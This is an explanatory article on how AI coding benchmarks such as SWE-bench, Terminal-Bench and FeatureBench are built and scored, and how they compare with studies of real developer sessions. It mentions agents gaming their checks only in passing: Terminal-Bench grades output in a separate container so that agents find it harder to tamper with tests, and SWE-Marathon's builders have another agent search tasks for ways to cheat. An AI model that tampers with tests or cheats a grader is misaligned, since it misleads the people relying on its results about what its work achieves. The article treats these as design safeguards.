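# What benchmarks for AI coding tools measure and what they miss

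## How a coding benchmark produces a score

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with a procedure for scoring attempts at them. The score is usually the percentage of tasks for which the AI system produced code that passed a set of automated tests. AI companies publish these scores when they release a model, researchers use them to track progress, and businesses consult them when choosing a coding tool. What a developer can learn from a score depends heavily on decisions the benchmark's builders made when designing it.

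Nearly every coding benchmark has the same five parts. The task description states what the code should do. The starting code may be one empty function or a whole repository, which is a project's code and its history of changes. The environment is the setup in which the code runs, made up of an operating system, a version of the programming language and the other software packages the project relies on. The agent is the system under test. In older benchmarks this was a language model that only returned text, but today it is usually a coding agent, a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it declares the task done. The software around the model, which supplies its tools, instructions and memory, is called the harness, and changing the harness alone can move a score considerably. The grader determines whether a solution counts as correct, and is usually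 a set of tests that the agent cannot see.

### From short functions to real repositories

HumanEval has these parts in their simplest form. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced it along with Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code. For each of HumanEval's 164 problems, a model receives the first line of a Python function and a short description of what the function should do, often with an example or two, and has to write the rest. One problem calls for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions of a list, counting positions from zero, so the list 5, 8, 7, 1 gives 12. The grader runs the finished function against an average of 7.7 unit tests per problem, which are small programs that call the function with known inputs and compare the outputs with the right answers.

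Researchers had often scored generated code by its textual similarity to a reference solution. Chen and colleagues ran the code instead, arguing that a great many different programs do the same thing. They also found that wrong programs from their model, Codex, often scored higher on similarity than right ones. They wrote every problem by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of the code on GitHub, the main site where programmers share and manage projects, and solutions to existing exercises were already there. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each.

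A HumanEval problem is self-contained and fits on a screen, but in an existing project a programmer may have to find the fault among thousands of files before changing anything. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests that kind of work with 2,294 tasks from 12 popular open-source Python projects, including the web framework Django and the algebra system SymPy. Each task is based on one or more issues, the public tickets in which people report bugs or request features. The best model in the paper's main comparison, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. A keyword search picked some files from the repository, and the model had to write the whole change in one response without running any code.

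### One task from code change to verdict

A SWE-bench task starts from a fix that a human developer has already made. On GitHub, a developer proposes a change as a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it into the code if they accept it. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 93,000 pull requests and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. That left 11,407 candidate tasks.

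OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces one of the tasks that came out of this process. The task concerns kernS, a SymPy function that converts a typed formula into a symbolic expression. Someone had reported that kernS crashed on the formula (2*x)/(x-1) because the code used a variable before giving it a value. A developer fixed the function and, in the same pull request, added a line to the project's tests requiring kernS to turn this formula into the correct expression.

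A script turns the pull request into a task by first splitting it into two patches, or sets of code changes. The test patch contains the changes to files with a word such as "test" in their path, and the gold patch, which is the reference solution, contains all the others. The script then returns the repository to the state the developer started from, with the bug still in it. The task description consists of the issue's title and text, plus any comments posted before the developer's first recorded change, since later ones might give the solution away. For kernS, the description is only a title, three lines of code that trigger the crash, and the resulting error.

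The tests need an environment to run in. Jimenez and colleagues built the environments by hand, one for each release version of each project, using the project's documentation to find the right Python version, packages and installation command. In 2024 OpenAI and the SWE-bench team moved the evaluation into containers. Each container starts from a container image, which is a stored copy of an environment, so every run begins in the same state.

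Inside the environment, the builders run the tests twice, once with only the test patch in place and once with the gold patch added. Tests that fail the first time and pass the second are fail-to-pass tests. The extended kernS test is one of these, since it crashes on the old code and passes on the repaired code. Tests that pass both times are pass-to-pass tests, which catch regressions, meaning things that worked before a change and no longer work after it. The builders discard a candidate if it has no fail-to-pass test, if it will not install, or if its tests appear to rely on a function name that only the developer's solution introduced. About one pull request in forty became a task. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

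The agent receives the issue text and the old code, but not the tests or the gold patch, and submits its own patch. The grader resets the repository, installs the project, adds the test patch, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. The attempt succeeds only if all the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests pass. A patch that doesn't apply scores zero.

The grader never compares the agent's code with the gold patch, so a different repair of kernS can succeed. It also gives no partial credit, so a patch that fixes the crash but breaks one older behaviour gets the same zero as a patch that changes nothing. Because the pass-to-pass tests come only from the test files that the developer edited, they can miss damage elsewhere in the project. The resolve rate, which is the number companies quote, is the share of tasks whose final code the grader accepts.

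An automatic filter cannot judge whether an issue contains enough information to act on, or whether a test would reject a valid fix. OpenAI therefore worked with 93 professional developers to review 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and a serious objection from any one of them was enough to discard it. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. Some tasks had both problems, and some had other faults. In total, the review removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI assembled the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest. GPT-4o, in its best harness, resolved 33.2% of them, compared with 16% of the original benchmark. The new set contained a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which fits OpenAI's explanation that flaws in the original benchmark had caused many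 of the earlier failures.

### Counting repeated attempts

Language models choose their output partly at random, so the same agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Three measures account for this: pass@1 is the chance that one attempt succeeds, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed.

Chen and colleagues gave the standard way of estimating pass@k. Make n attempts at a task, where n is at least k, and count the c attempts that pass the tests. Then

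pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. Take an agent that makes ten attempts and succeeds in three. For k = 1 the estimate is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For k = 5 there are 252 ways to choose five attempts out of ten, and 21 of those groups consist entirely of failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The benchmark's score is the average of these estimates over all its tasks.

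Chen and colleagues warn against treating 0.30 as the true success rate and computing 1 − 0.7^5, which gives 0.83, because this method's estimates are too low on average. Their own formula avoids this bias by averaging over every group of k attempts, each of which is a fair trial of what k attempts can do.

The corresponding estimate for pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded. For the same ten attempts, it is 3/45, or about 0.07, when k = 2, and zero when k = 5, because only three attempts succeeded. At k = 5, the same ten attempts therefore score 0.92 on pass@k and 0 on pass^k.

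Chen and colleagues note that pass@k amounts to letting an oracle who knows the unit tests pick the best of k attempts. A developer with five candidate patches and no hidden tests has to find the good one by reading them. Pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, is closer to what someone needs when they hand over routine work and don't want to check it each time. The two measures can differ widely even for strong models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 88.0% with a single attempt and 99.2% within four on SRE-Bench, which tests working out what a compiled program does without its source code. If attempts at the same task are independent, its pass^4 is between 60% and 88%.

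### Where the scores stand in late 2026

Top scores on SWE-bench Verified are now close to 100%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, whose results R&D World (2026) tabulated in June, reports 95.0% for Fable 5. The same model scored 80.0% on SWE-bench Pro, a similar but harder benchmark from the company Scale AI. OpenAI had already abandoned Verified in February, when its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended Pro instead, citing faulty tests and contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks or their solutions in a model's training data. Both benchmarks have since disappeared from the headline tables. OpenAI's September announcement of GPT-6 Astra lists neither, nor does Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company's page for its November model, where the coding figures are 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 and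 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2.

Terminal-Bench also recurs in these tables. Its tasks are done in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, and go well beyond repairing code. *Terminal-Bench* (2026), the paper on version 2.0, describes 89 tasks, each with its own environment, a solution written by a person, and tests. Version 3.0 has 74 tasks in seven domains, and the agent may have to deliver a database snapshot, a mathematical proof or a design file instead of a patch. Terminal-Bench copies the agent's output into a separate container for grading, which makes it harder to tamper with the tests.

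A Terminal-Bench score means little without its version number. Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0, because the tasks had become harder. For version 4.0, the maintainers gave every task an eight-hour limit, repaired 19 tasks and removed eight. They removed two of the eight as "saturated" because all the latest models had solved them five times out of five, a criterion similar to pass^k. On version 4.0, OpenAI reports 44.5% for Fable 5, 55.8% for its successor Fable 5.1, and 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra.

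### What this construction leaves out

The process of turning pull requests into tasks favours small changes. The gold patch for one Django task adds only two lines. To become a task, a change must resolve a specific issue, include its own tests and, for Verified, satisfy reviewers who reject vague descriptions. A month-long team redesign with shifting requirements is unlikely to meet all those conditions. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) attributes the dominance of small, isolated bugs to this filtering, and reports that an experienced engineer could finish around 90% of the tasks in under an hour.

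The same procedure limits the user to a single message, the issue text that serves as the task description. Later comments in the original discussion responded to one developer's work, so they might make no sense to an agent that had taken a different approach. A follow-up request would also have to start from the agent's own code, which differs between agents, while the stored tests were written for one change from one starting point. The exchange therefore ends after the agent's first attempt is tested. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *SWE-Together* that most benchmarks for coding agents work this way, and that two agents with equal final scores may place very different burdens on the user.

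The record of an agent's run can look like a long conversation even when the user sent only one message. An agent repairing the function kernS might search for it, open the file, run the failing line, edit the code and run the line again. Each of these is a step, in which the agent uses a tool and the computer replies. A turn is a message from the user. Terminal-Bench's chart of attempts at version 3.0 has an axis reaching 1,250 steps, and all the steps in an attempt follow from one instruction. A benchmark like that is single-turn however long the agent works, whereas a multi-turn benchmark has several user messages.

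Having an agent work through many steps tests valuable skills, such as noticing and repairing its own mistakes, but it doesn't test whether the agent keeps to an earlier constraint after the user asks for something new. OpenAI says that models before GPT-6 Astra sometimes mistook a steering message, a correction sent while the model is working, for a new goal and lost track of the original request. An agent with this fault could still get a perfect score on SWE-bench.

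Coding benchmarks provide a ready-made environment because they grade with tests. Two agents' results are comparable only if the tests behave identically for both, so the builders install everything beforehand and the agent starts in a project that already runs. The score therefore excludes environment setup, which is the work of installing and configuring everything a project needs before its code can run. The need for a working environment probably also skews the choice of tasks, since SWE-bench left out candidates that would not install.

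Even specialists struggle to keep such environments working. Terminal-Bench (2026) found that nine tasks in version 2.0 relied on outside software or services that had changed since the benchmark was built, even though the images were fixed. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI runs only the 484 of 500 tasks that it has validated on its own infrastructure. An evaluator can drop the other sixteen and still report a score, but a developer whose project will not install has to fix the installation before the agent can run any tests.

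## Finding out what developers ask of coding agents

A developer who can't get a project to install needs different help from one who wants a bug fixed in a project that already runs. One score can't represent both equally well, so anyone building a benchmark or judging a score should first decide whose work it should represent. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) argue in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* that benchmark builders should name a target and then measure it. They define a target by its group of users, the product, a rule for which sessions to include, and the period of measurement.

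Some benchmark builders choose by hand which kinds of users to represent. Each of the 80 coding tasks in *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) is written as a request from a developer, an algorithm engineer, a product manager, a quality tester or an operations worker. Developers account for 30 of the tasks and operations staff for ten. Only records of real use can show whether those proportions suit a given company or tool.

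### The JetBrains sessions

Slinko and colleagues work at JetBrains, which makes integrated development environments (IDEs), the programs in which many developers write and run code. They obtained 4,782 sessions, each a conversation between a software engineer and a coding agent inside an IDE during everyday work. They analysed only the users' messages, about 14,000 in total, and had a language model sort each one by its main request into one of 16 types. These include bug fix, new feature, planning, code review and execution, which means running a command, test or deployment.

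Bug fixes made up 25.9% of the messages and new features 18.9%. In sessions with at least three messages, 9.7% of messages were general programming questions and 6.1% asked how the project's own code works. Users also changed the type of request as they went along, for example from a new feature to a question about existing behaviour, then to planning and a review. When the same model labelled the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, it classed 93.8% of them as new features or bug fixes.

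The labels are rough. Slinko and colleagues had three models label the same 100 sessions, and on average two models gave a message the same label 76.1% of the time. This measures consistency, not accuracy, because the models can share a mistake and there were no human labels to check them against. Still, disagreement over about one message in four is too small to explain the gap between 93.8% and about 45%, especially as one model labelled both sides of the comparison. The 6.1% and 9.7% for the smaller categories could easily shift, because it is often a matter of judgement whether a message is about the project's code or about programming in general.

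Session lengths don't depend on the labels. Of the 4,782 sessions, 50.9% contain a single user message and 33% contain three or more, so a single-turn benchmark has the same form as the most common kind of session. But single-message sessions contain only about 17% of all the messages, while those with three or more contain roughly 70%. Most of the evidence about how an agent handles a typical message is therefore in the longer sessions.

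### How much developers write

Two larger public collections show what the messages look like. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,579 sessions with the coding assistants Cursor and GitHub Copilot, containing 74,998 messages from 899 developers. The developers had saved their chat histories with a tool called SpecStory and uploaded the files to public repositories along with their code. Most of the projects were small and new. Two thirds had a single contributor, and the median project had 15 commits (saved sets of changes) over four active days.

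The median session in this collection has three user messages and the longest has 156. A third of the messages are 50 characters or shorter, like "Nope, still gray.", which makes sense only to someone who has followed the conversation. Another 9% exceed 1,000 characters, often because the developer pasted in an error log or background material. Only 5.9% of messages ask for something new to be built, while 24.8% ask for changes to code that already exists or is in progress. Tang and colleagues conclude that developers specify the work gradually, by reacting to what the assistant produces.

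They also found that the next session in a project tends to continue the same kind of work, and suggest that developers are opening new sessions to clear out long conversations. Some of the single-message sessions at JetBrains may therefore be fragments of longer jobs. Others may be requests that the agent handled at once, or that the developer gave up on. The user's messages alone aren't enough to distinguish these cases.

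The other collection, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), contains sessions from developers who had installed a logging tool from the company Entire and published the logs with their code. By September 2026 it held almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users and 707 repositories, with more than 229,000 user messages. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

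*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 opening messages from SWE-chat with 1,229 task descriptions from SWE-bench Verified and Pro. In 88% of the real requests, the developer stated the problem with little or no further detail, such as the steps that trigger a bug or the behaviour they wanted instead. Only 7% of the benchmark descriptions gave so little detail. The real requests average 1,427 characters, against 1,672 to 2,776 in four benchmarks. This gap is smaller than the difference in detail would suggest, probably because some developers paste in long material.

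To see whether this matters, Kim and colleagues rewrote 381 benchmark tasks in the style of the real requests without changing the code or tests. Resolve rates fell for all seven models, by an average of 6.4 percentage points. For bug fixes, stating the desired behaviour raised the resolve rate by about eight points, while including steps to reproduce the bug made no measurable difference. In practice a developer could supply the missing detail in a second message, but SWE-bench doesn't allow one, so the drop shows the effect of a sparse request without any follow-up.

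### How often they object, and what happens to the code

Baumann and colleagues had language models label the SWE-chat sessions. The most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal throughout and makes precise technical corrections. Others gave vague instructions and left the decisions to the agent, or changed their goal partway through. In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that it had failed. They interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

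The pushback figure includes users who change the requirements midway, which may be no fault of the agent, so it isn't an error rate. The labelling model also matched the human verdict on whether a message was pushback in only 79 of 100 test cases. Tang and colleagues used narrower categories. In their data, 24.0% of messages report a failure and 7.2% redirect an assistant that has misunderstood, for a combined total of at most 31%. Even at this lower rate, users report a failure or correct a misunderstanding every few messages, which a benchmark that ends after the first attempt doesn't test.

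Users can object often and still get a good result. A model rated each SWE-chat session from 0 to 100 and gave 87.5% of them at least 50. In many of those sessions, the user presumably did not accept the agent's first attempt, which a single-turn benchmark would have counted as a failure.

SWE-chat also links sessions to the code that developers committed. Of the lines the agents wrote, 59.4% ended up in a commit, and users chose not to keep most of the rest. The 59.4% figure is probably too high, because the collection leaves out sessions whose output the user abandoned completely. It could also be too low if developers reuse deleted code in another form, but Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions and found that 92 left no trace in the commit. Discarded code isn't necessarily faulty, since the developer may have changed their mind.

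Committed code can have problems that ordinary tests miss. Baumann and colleagues scanned commits with Semgrep, a program that checks code for known security weaknesses. They found 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 lines in commits where the agent had written at least 99% of the code, compared with 0.12 in commits written entirely by people. A third of the weaknesses fall under one rule about how automated workflows refer to outside software, so the gap may be weak evidence about more serious flaws.

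### Comparing a benchmark with its users

Slinko and colleagues propose a way to express how much a benchmark differs from the use it should represent. They describe any collection of sessions by its Task Flow, which consists of three distributions: how long the sessions are, how common each type of request is, and how often one type follows another. These transitions add information about order. Two collections may contain the same number of feature requests and reviews, but in one the reviews come right after the agent has written a feature, so the agent has to judge its own work.

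The TaskFlow Alignment Score, or TFAS, compares the Task Flow of a benchmark with that of the target:

TFAS = 100 · (S_L · S_T · S_R)^(1/3)

Here S_L is the similarity of the session lengths, S_T that of the request types and S_R that of the transitions. Each S is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions as their mean distance from the average of the two. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common.

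Suppose that half of the developers' requests are bug fixes and half are questions, while the benchmark contains only bug fixes. The average of the two is 75% fixes and 25% questions. The distance of the developers' requests from this average is

0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.25) ≈ 0.21

and that of the benchmark is log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.42. The mean is 0.31, so S_T is 0.69. A benchmark that omits half of what people ask for still gets 0.69 on this component, so a TFAS of 70 is a much weaker match than the number suggests.

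Slinko and colleagues calculated the TFAS for a version of SWE-bench Pro that delivers each task in three messages. Its similarities to the JetBrains sessions with three or more messages were 0.491 for length, 0.740 for request types and 0.582 for transitions. The cube root of their product, multiplied by 100, gives a TFAS of 59.6. Adding questions about the project's code in well-chosen places raised the score to 77.8.

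The formula multiplies the three components, so a zero in one makes the whole score zero. The original SWE-bench Pro scores zero because all its tasks have one message and the target excludes sessions that short. Without this filter, the target would include every JetBrains session, half of which have one message, and the length component would be about 0.70. Slinko and colleagues therefore treat the filter as part of the target's definition, and anyone quoting a TFAS needs to state the filter too.

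The transitions are the least reliable component. There are about 200 possible ones, most of them rare, and each depends on two labels. If two models agree on 76.1% of labels and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on both ends of a transition only about 58% of the time. The TFAS ranged from 75.6 to 77.8 depending on where the added questions went, and labelling errors could plausibly produce a difference that large. Slinko and colleagues advise builders to resample whole sessions and check that the components stay stable before settling on a target.

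TFAS also does not account for task difficulty, project size or how clearly the user writes. Matching the usual frequencies leaves very few rare requests, including dangerous ones such as a command that deletes data. Slinko and colleagues recommend testing those separately.

### Whether one pattern of use fits everyone

Slinko and colleagues claim that no single pattern of use is realistic for all coding agents. To test this, they applied their labels to 1,000 sessions from each of three public collections: SpecStory, the source Tang and colleagues used; DataClaw, a set of sessions shared by users of various agents; and SWE-chat. Sessions with at least three messages made up 52% of the SpecStory sample, 59% of the DataClaw sample and 70% of the SWE-chat sample, compared with 33% at JetBrains. The mix of requests in SpecStory was closest to that at JetBrains but included more planning. Requests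 to run commands dominated DataClaw, while both commands and planning dominated SWE-chat.

A benchmark that fits one group can therefore fit another badly. With questions added at random positions, the three-message version of SWE-bench Pro scored 77.1 against the JetBrains target, and a similar version scored 45.6 against SWE-chat. The comparison is loose because the second test used only 64 tasks and different questions, and its target seems to have included short sessions. But the similarity of request types also fell, from 0.815 to 0.539.

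Usage changes over time too. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share devoted to operating software, which includes deploying and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%. A benchmark that matched Claude Code usage in October would have had too large a share of repair work by April.

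Results vary between studies partly because the studies use different categories. Baumann and colleagues report that the most common specific request in SWE-chat is to understand existing code, but under the JetBrains labels, most requests in the same collection are commands or planning. The shares below are therefore only roughly comparable.

| Source | What gets a label | Fixing faults | Building something new | Understanding existing code |
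|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slinko and colleagues | each message | 25.9% | 18.9% | 6.1% (longer sessions) |
| Baumann and colleagues | each message | 12.1% | 12.1% | 18.2% |
| Tang and colleagues | each message, several labels allowed | 24.0% | 5.9% | 8.2% |
| Anthropic | each session | 26% | 25% | 14% (includes planning) |
| SWE-bench Pro, in the JetBrains labels | each task | 39.1% | 54.7% | at most 6.2% |

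The claim holds for the exact proportions, but in every sample, fixing bugs and building new things together make up about half of the work or less, compared with almost all of SWE-bench Pro. Builders with no usage data of their own can rely on this pattern.

Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Eval*, found the same imbalance in a different sample. They drew 20,000 sessions at random from online coding-agent traffic in June and July 2026, and 14,603 of these involved code. Bug fixing accounted for 13.8% of the coding sessions labelled by task type, against 67.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, Multilingual and Pro combined. Nearly half of the coding sessions had no such label, but even if every unlabelled session were a bug fix, the share would be 55%, still less than in the benchmarks.

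### Who and what the samples leave out

Company work on private code is the largest gap in the public collections. SWE-chat and SpecStory both depend on developers who publish their conversations, and about 16% of the SWE-chat sessions come from the repository of Entire, the company that makes the logging tool. Tang and colleagues also removed 1,705 sessions with terminal agents because the logs mixed users' messages with tool output. The JetBrains sample is probably closer to professional work, but it covers one company's products, and outsiders can't check the labels because the sessions are not public.

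Anthropic also left out sessions with no person taking part, such as those started by a script, though it describes these sessions as a substantial share of activity. For that kind of work, a single instruction with no follow-up may be a more realistic test than a benchmark modeled on conversations.

Records of use also leave out work that developers don't give to agents. Developers may do a job themselves if they expect an agent to fail at it, so a benchmark based on current use will tend to underrepresent work that agents do badly. The rapid changes in the Claude Code figures suggest that what people delegate depends partly on what the tools can do at the time.

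Benchmark builders lose more of the real work when they turn sessions into tasks. Shi and colleagues picked 300 sessions that closely matched their traffic, then kept 129 for the benchmark. They excluded trivial edits, simple lookups, requests that need private systems, and requests that only involve setup, such as getting a project to install.

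## Choosing tasks of realistic size

Shi and colleagues dropped trivial edits when they turned sessions into tasks, but small jobs are much easier to turn into tasks than large ones. In SWE-bench Verified, the average reference solution changes 14 lines of code. Newer benchmarks have tasks fifty to two hundred times as large, but they usually have fewer tasks, longer descriptions or both.

### Why tasks taken from merged changes are small

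SWE-bench builds each task from a single pull request and the issue it resolves, which together provide the tests, description and starting state. This works well for small fixes but poorly for large new features.

A developer who fixes a crash in an existing function usually keeps the function's name, so the tests for that fix also work on someone else's fix. A new feature brings new functions, and its tests call them by the names the developer chose. An agent that chooses other names will fail the tests, however good its code is. Jimenez and colleagues discarded candidate tasks that seemed to have this problem, which excludes a larger share of new features than of bug fixes.

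The description could list the names, but few developers write issues that way. An issue of 189 words, the average in SWE-bench Verified, is enough to report a crash but too short to specify every detail of a change of several hundred lines. Reviewers who reject vague descriptions will therefore probably reject most tasks that need changes that large.

Large features also tend to be added in pieces. *FeatureBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a feature often spans several pull requests made at different times, with nothing to link them. A script that makes one task from each pull request then splits the feature across several tasks. The project's history may contain no version with everything except this feature, so a task covering the whole feature would have no ready-made starting state.

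Brand and Denain cite an Amazon analysis that classed 87% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does.

### Measures of size

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) compares the sizes of published benchmarks, and the table below gives its figures for six of them. People wrote DeepSWE's tasks by hand, while FeatureBench and SWE-EVO take theirs from features and releases of existing projects. Commit0 requires the agent to write the contents of a whole Python library. The last column gives the margin of error, in percentage points, for an agent that solves half the tasks.

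| Benchmark | Tasks | Repositories | Words in the description | Lines in the reference patch | Margin at a 50% score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 12 | 189 | 14 | ±4.4 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,865 | 41 | 462 | 170 | ±2.3 |
| SWE-EVO | 48 | 7 | 2,400 | 611 | ±13.6 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 91 | 302 | 701 | ±9.1 |
| FeatureBench | 200 | 24 | 4,800 | 790 | ±6.9 |
| Commit0 | 54 | 54 | over 7,000 | over 3,000 | ±12.9 |

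Which benchmark has the largest tasks depends on how size is measured. FeatureBench has longer patches than SWE-EVO, but a SWE-EVO patch touches more files (an average of 21, compared with 16) and more functions (51, compared with 29), because it covers a release, which bundles unrelated changes. In the original SWE-bench, the average patch touches 1.7 files.

DeepSWE's task descriptions are unusually short, at 302 words for a 701-line change. The agent therefore has to decide far more by itself than in FeatureBench, where the description runs to 4,800 words. Among the large-task benchmarks, DeepSWE's descriptions are also the closest in length to real requests, since the opening messages that Kim and colleagues studied average roughly 250 words.

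Hours of human work are easier to interpret than lines of code, but nearly all the published figures are estimates. The developers who reviewed SWE-bench Verified estimated how long each task would take an experienced engineer who knew the code. Brand and Denain report that the reviewers put 39% of the tasks at under 15 minutes, 52% at 15 minutes to an hour, 8% at one to four hours, and only three tasks at longer than that. Tasks with longer estimates also had larger patches, averaging 5 changed lines in the under-15-minute group, 14 in the next group, and 50 in the one-to-four-hour group.

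These time estimates may be too low. The evaluation group METR had engineers fix four of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, and the work took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to correct the estimates, and the engineers may not have known the code.

Time estimates for larger tasks are even rougher. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) says that a professional may need hours to days to complete one of its tasks. *LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) estimates that its 20 command-line tasks take over 1,000 minutes each on average, compared with 207 for Terminal-Bench 2.0.

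The number of tokens (word fragments that language models read and write) an agent uses is a poor substitute for either measure. On one set of 20 large tasks, GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens per attempt in one harness and 4.8 million in another.

### Writing large tasks by hand

People who write tasks by hand can choose any size and aren't limited to changes that a project happened to make. The tasks in SWE-Marathon are among the largest written this way. Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) estimate that an expert would need between 40 and 400 hours for each one. Eight of the tasks ask for a copy or translation of existing software, five for a working clone of a product such as Slack or Excel, five for machine-learning work, and two for optimisation.

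In one task, the agent has to build a C compiler, and the grader compares its behaviour with that of the standard compiler gcc in 896 tests. In another, the agent has to build a clone of Slack that passes 143 tests of its messaging functions and crash recovery. A second AI agent then uses the clone through its interface and gives it a separate score. The final score is the lower of the two, so a clone with a correct server but an unusable interface fails.

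Hidden tests cause the same problem here as in mined tasks, but on a larger scale, because the instructions would have to spell out everything the tests expect. Desai and colleagues get around this by giving the agent a set of visible tests in most tasks and keeping stricter ones for the final grade. They accept a task only if a human-written solution passes and an agent that does nothing fails. They also run a few trial attempts, read the logs to see whether failures come from the agent or from a faulty task, and have another agent look for ways to cheat.

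Thirteen combinations of model and harness, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made five attempts at each task. None solved more than 30%. In a subset of 526 failures attributable to the agent, covering about half of the tasks, 42% came from code that didn't work and 31% from running out of time. The time limits ranged from two to ten hours, but the agents were not given this information. An agent given a two-hour limit in its instructions might have planned differently, so the scores may partly reflect the decision to withhold the limits.

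Newer models do better on long tasks. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, whose first version was a set of 17 multi-hour tasks that Desai and colleagues count among the closest to their own.

These sets are small because writing tasks by hand is slow. Feng and colleagues needed an average of 40 hours to build one LongCLI-Bench task, or about 800 hours for all 20. They started from 958 university programming assignments and 50 workflows from research and engineering, ran the assignments through OpenAI's agent Codex, and dropped those it handled easily. The best agents, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in Claude Code, solved 16.7% of the remaining tasks. That figure is low partly because the builders had already removed the long assignments that a current agent could do.

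### Cutting out features and releases

FeatureBench avoids most of the manual work by creating starting states that never existed in the project's history. Suppose a plotting library has a file of tests for one type of chart. Zhou and colleagues run that file and five other test files chosen at random, and record which functions call which. A language model picks out the functions that the chart tests are mainly about. A program then follows the calls outward from those functions and removes each function it reaches, unless the other five files also used it.

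The result is a library without that type of chart. The chart tests must now fail while the other five test files still pass, and restoring the code must make every test pass. A language model then writes the description from the removed code and its documentation, including the exact name, location, inputs and outputs of each function the tests will call. The coding tool therefore doesn't have to guess these names, but the descriptions are far longer than those developers write. The only manual step is specifying how to install each project, which took less than an hour for all 24.

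If the removed code also served parts of the library that the five other files don't exercise, those parts may now be broken without anyone noticing.

Zhou and colleagues selected 200 tasks, each requiring more than 100 lines of code, from 3,825 environments made in this way. The grader works like the one in SWE-bench. In late 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex solved 12.5% and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 11.0%. On the tasks from projects that SWE-bench also uses, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 5.2%, compared with 74.4% on SWE-bench Verified. Both agents are now about a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current agents would perform. The difference between Claude Opus 4.5's scores on the two benchmarks is more useful, because the model and the projects were the same.

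Each task in *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) covers a whole release. The benchmark draws on SWE-bench-style tasks whose starting state is exactly a published version of a project. It replaces the issue with the release notes for the next version, along with the text of any issues and pull requests that the notes link to. The agent has to make all the changes at once. Automatic filters left a few hundred candidates, and manual checks of the notes, code and tests reduced these to 48.

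Tasks have an average of 81 fail-to-pass tests, but a few very large tasks raise the average. About 19% of tasks have only one. A single test can hardly cover a release note with several items, so an agent could pass some of these tasks without implementing most of the release.

Le and colleagues describe GPT-5.4's 25% as the best result, but in their results table GLM-4.7, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, solved 39.6% of tasks in the SWE-agent harness. The same model solved 4.2% in another harness, OpenHands. A difference that large means the score depends on the harness as well as the model, so comparing models on SWE-EVO requires running them in the same harness.

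### Rebuilding a whole program

A finished program can define a very large task without a long written description, because its behaviour specifies what to build. Commit0 partly uses this approach. It empties the functions in 54 Python libraries and has the agent fill them in. The agent keeps the file layout, function names and tests, so the original developers have already made the design decisions.

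*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) removes the layout as well. The agent receives a compiled program, which it can run but not read, and the program's user documentation. It must write source code that reproduces the program's behavior, in any language and without internet access. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to the video converter FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter. The median program has 8,635 lines of source code, and the largest has 2.7 million.

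An agent with access to the source code built the grader by running each original program on many inputs and recording the outputs as tests. It added tests until they exercised as much of the code as possible. Yang and colleagues then discarded tests that gave varying results or that a dummy program could pass, which left a median of 770 per task. In a sample of 100 projects, the tests ran 80% of the code on average, compared with 57% for the developers' own tests. Because the tests check only what the program does, they never depend on function names, and an agent attempting the task can find the expected result of any command by running the original.

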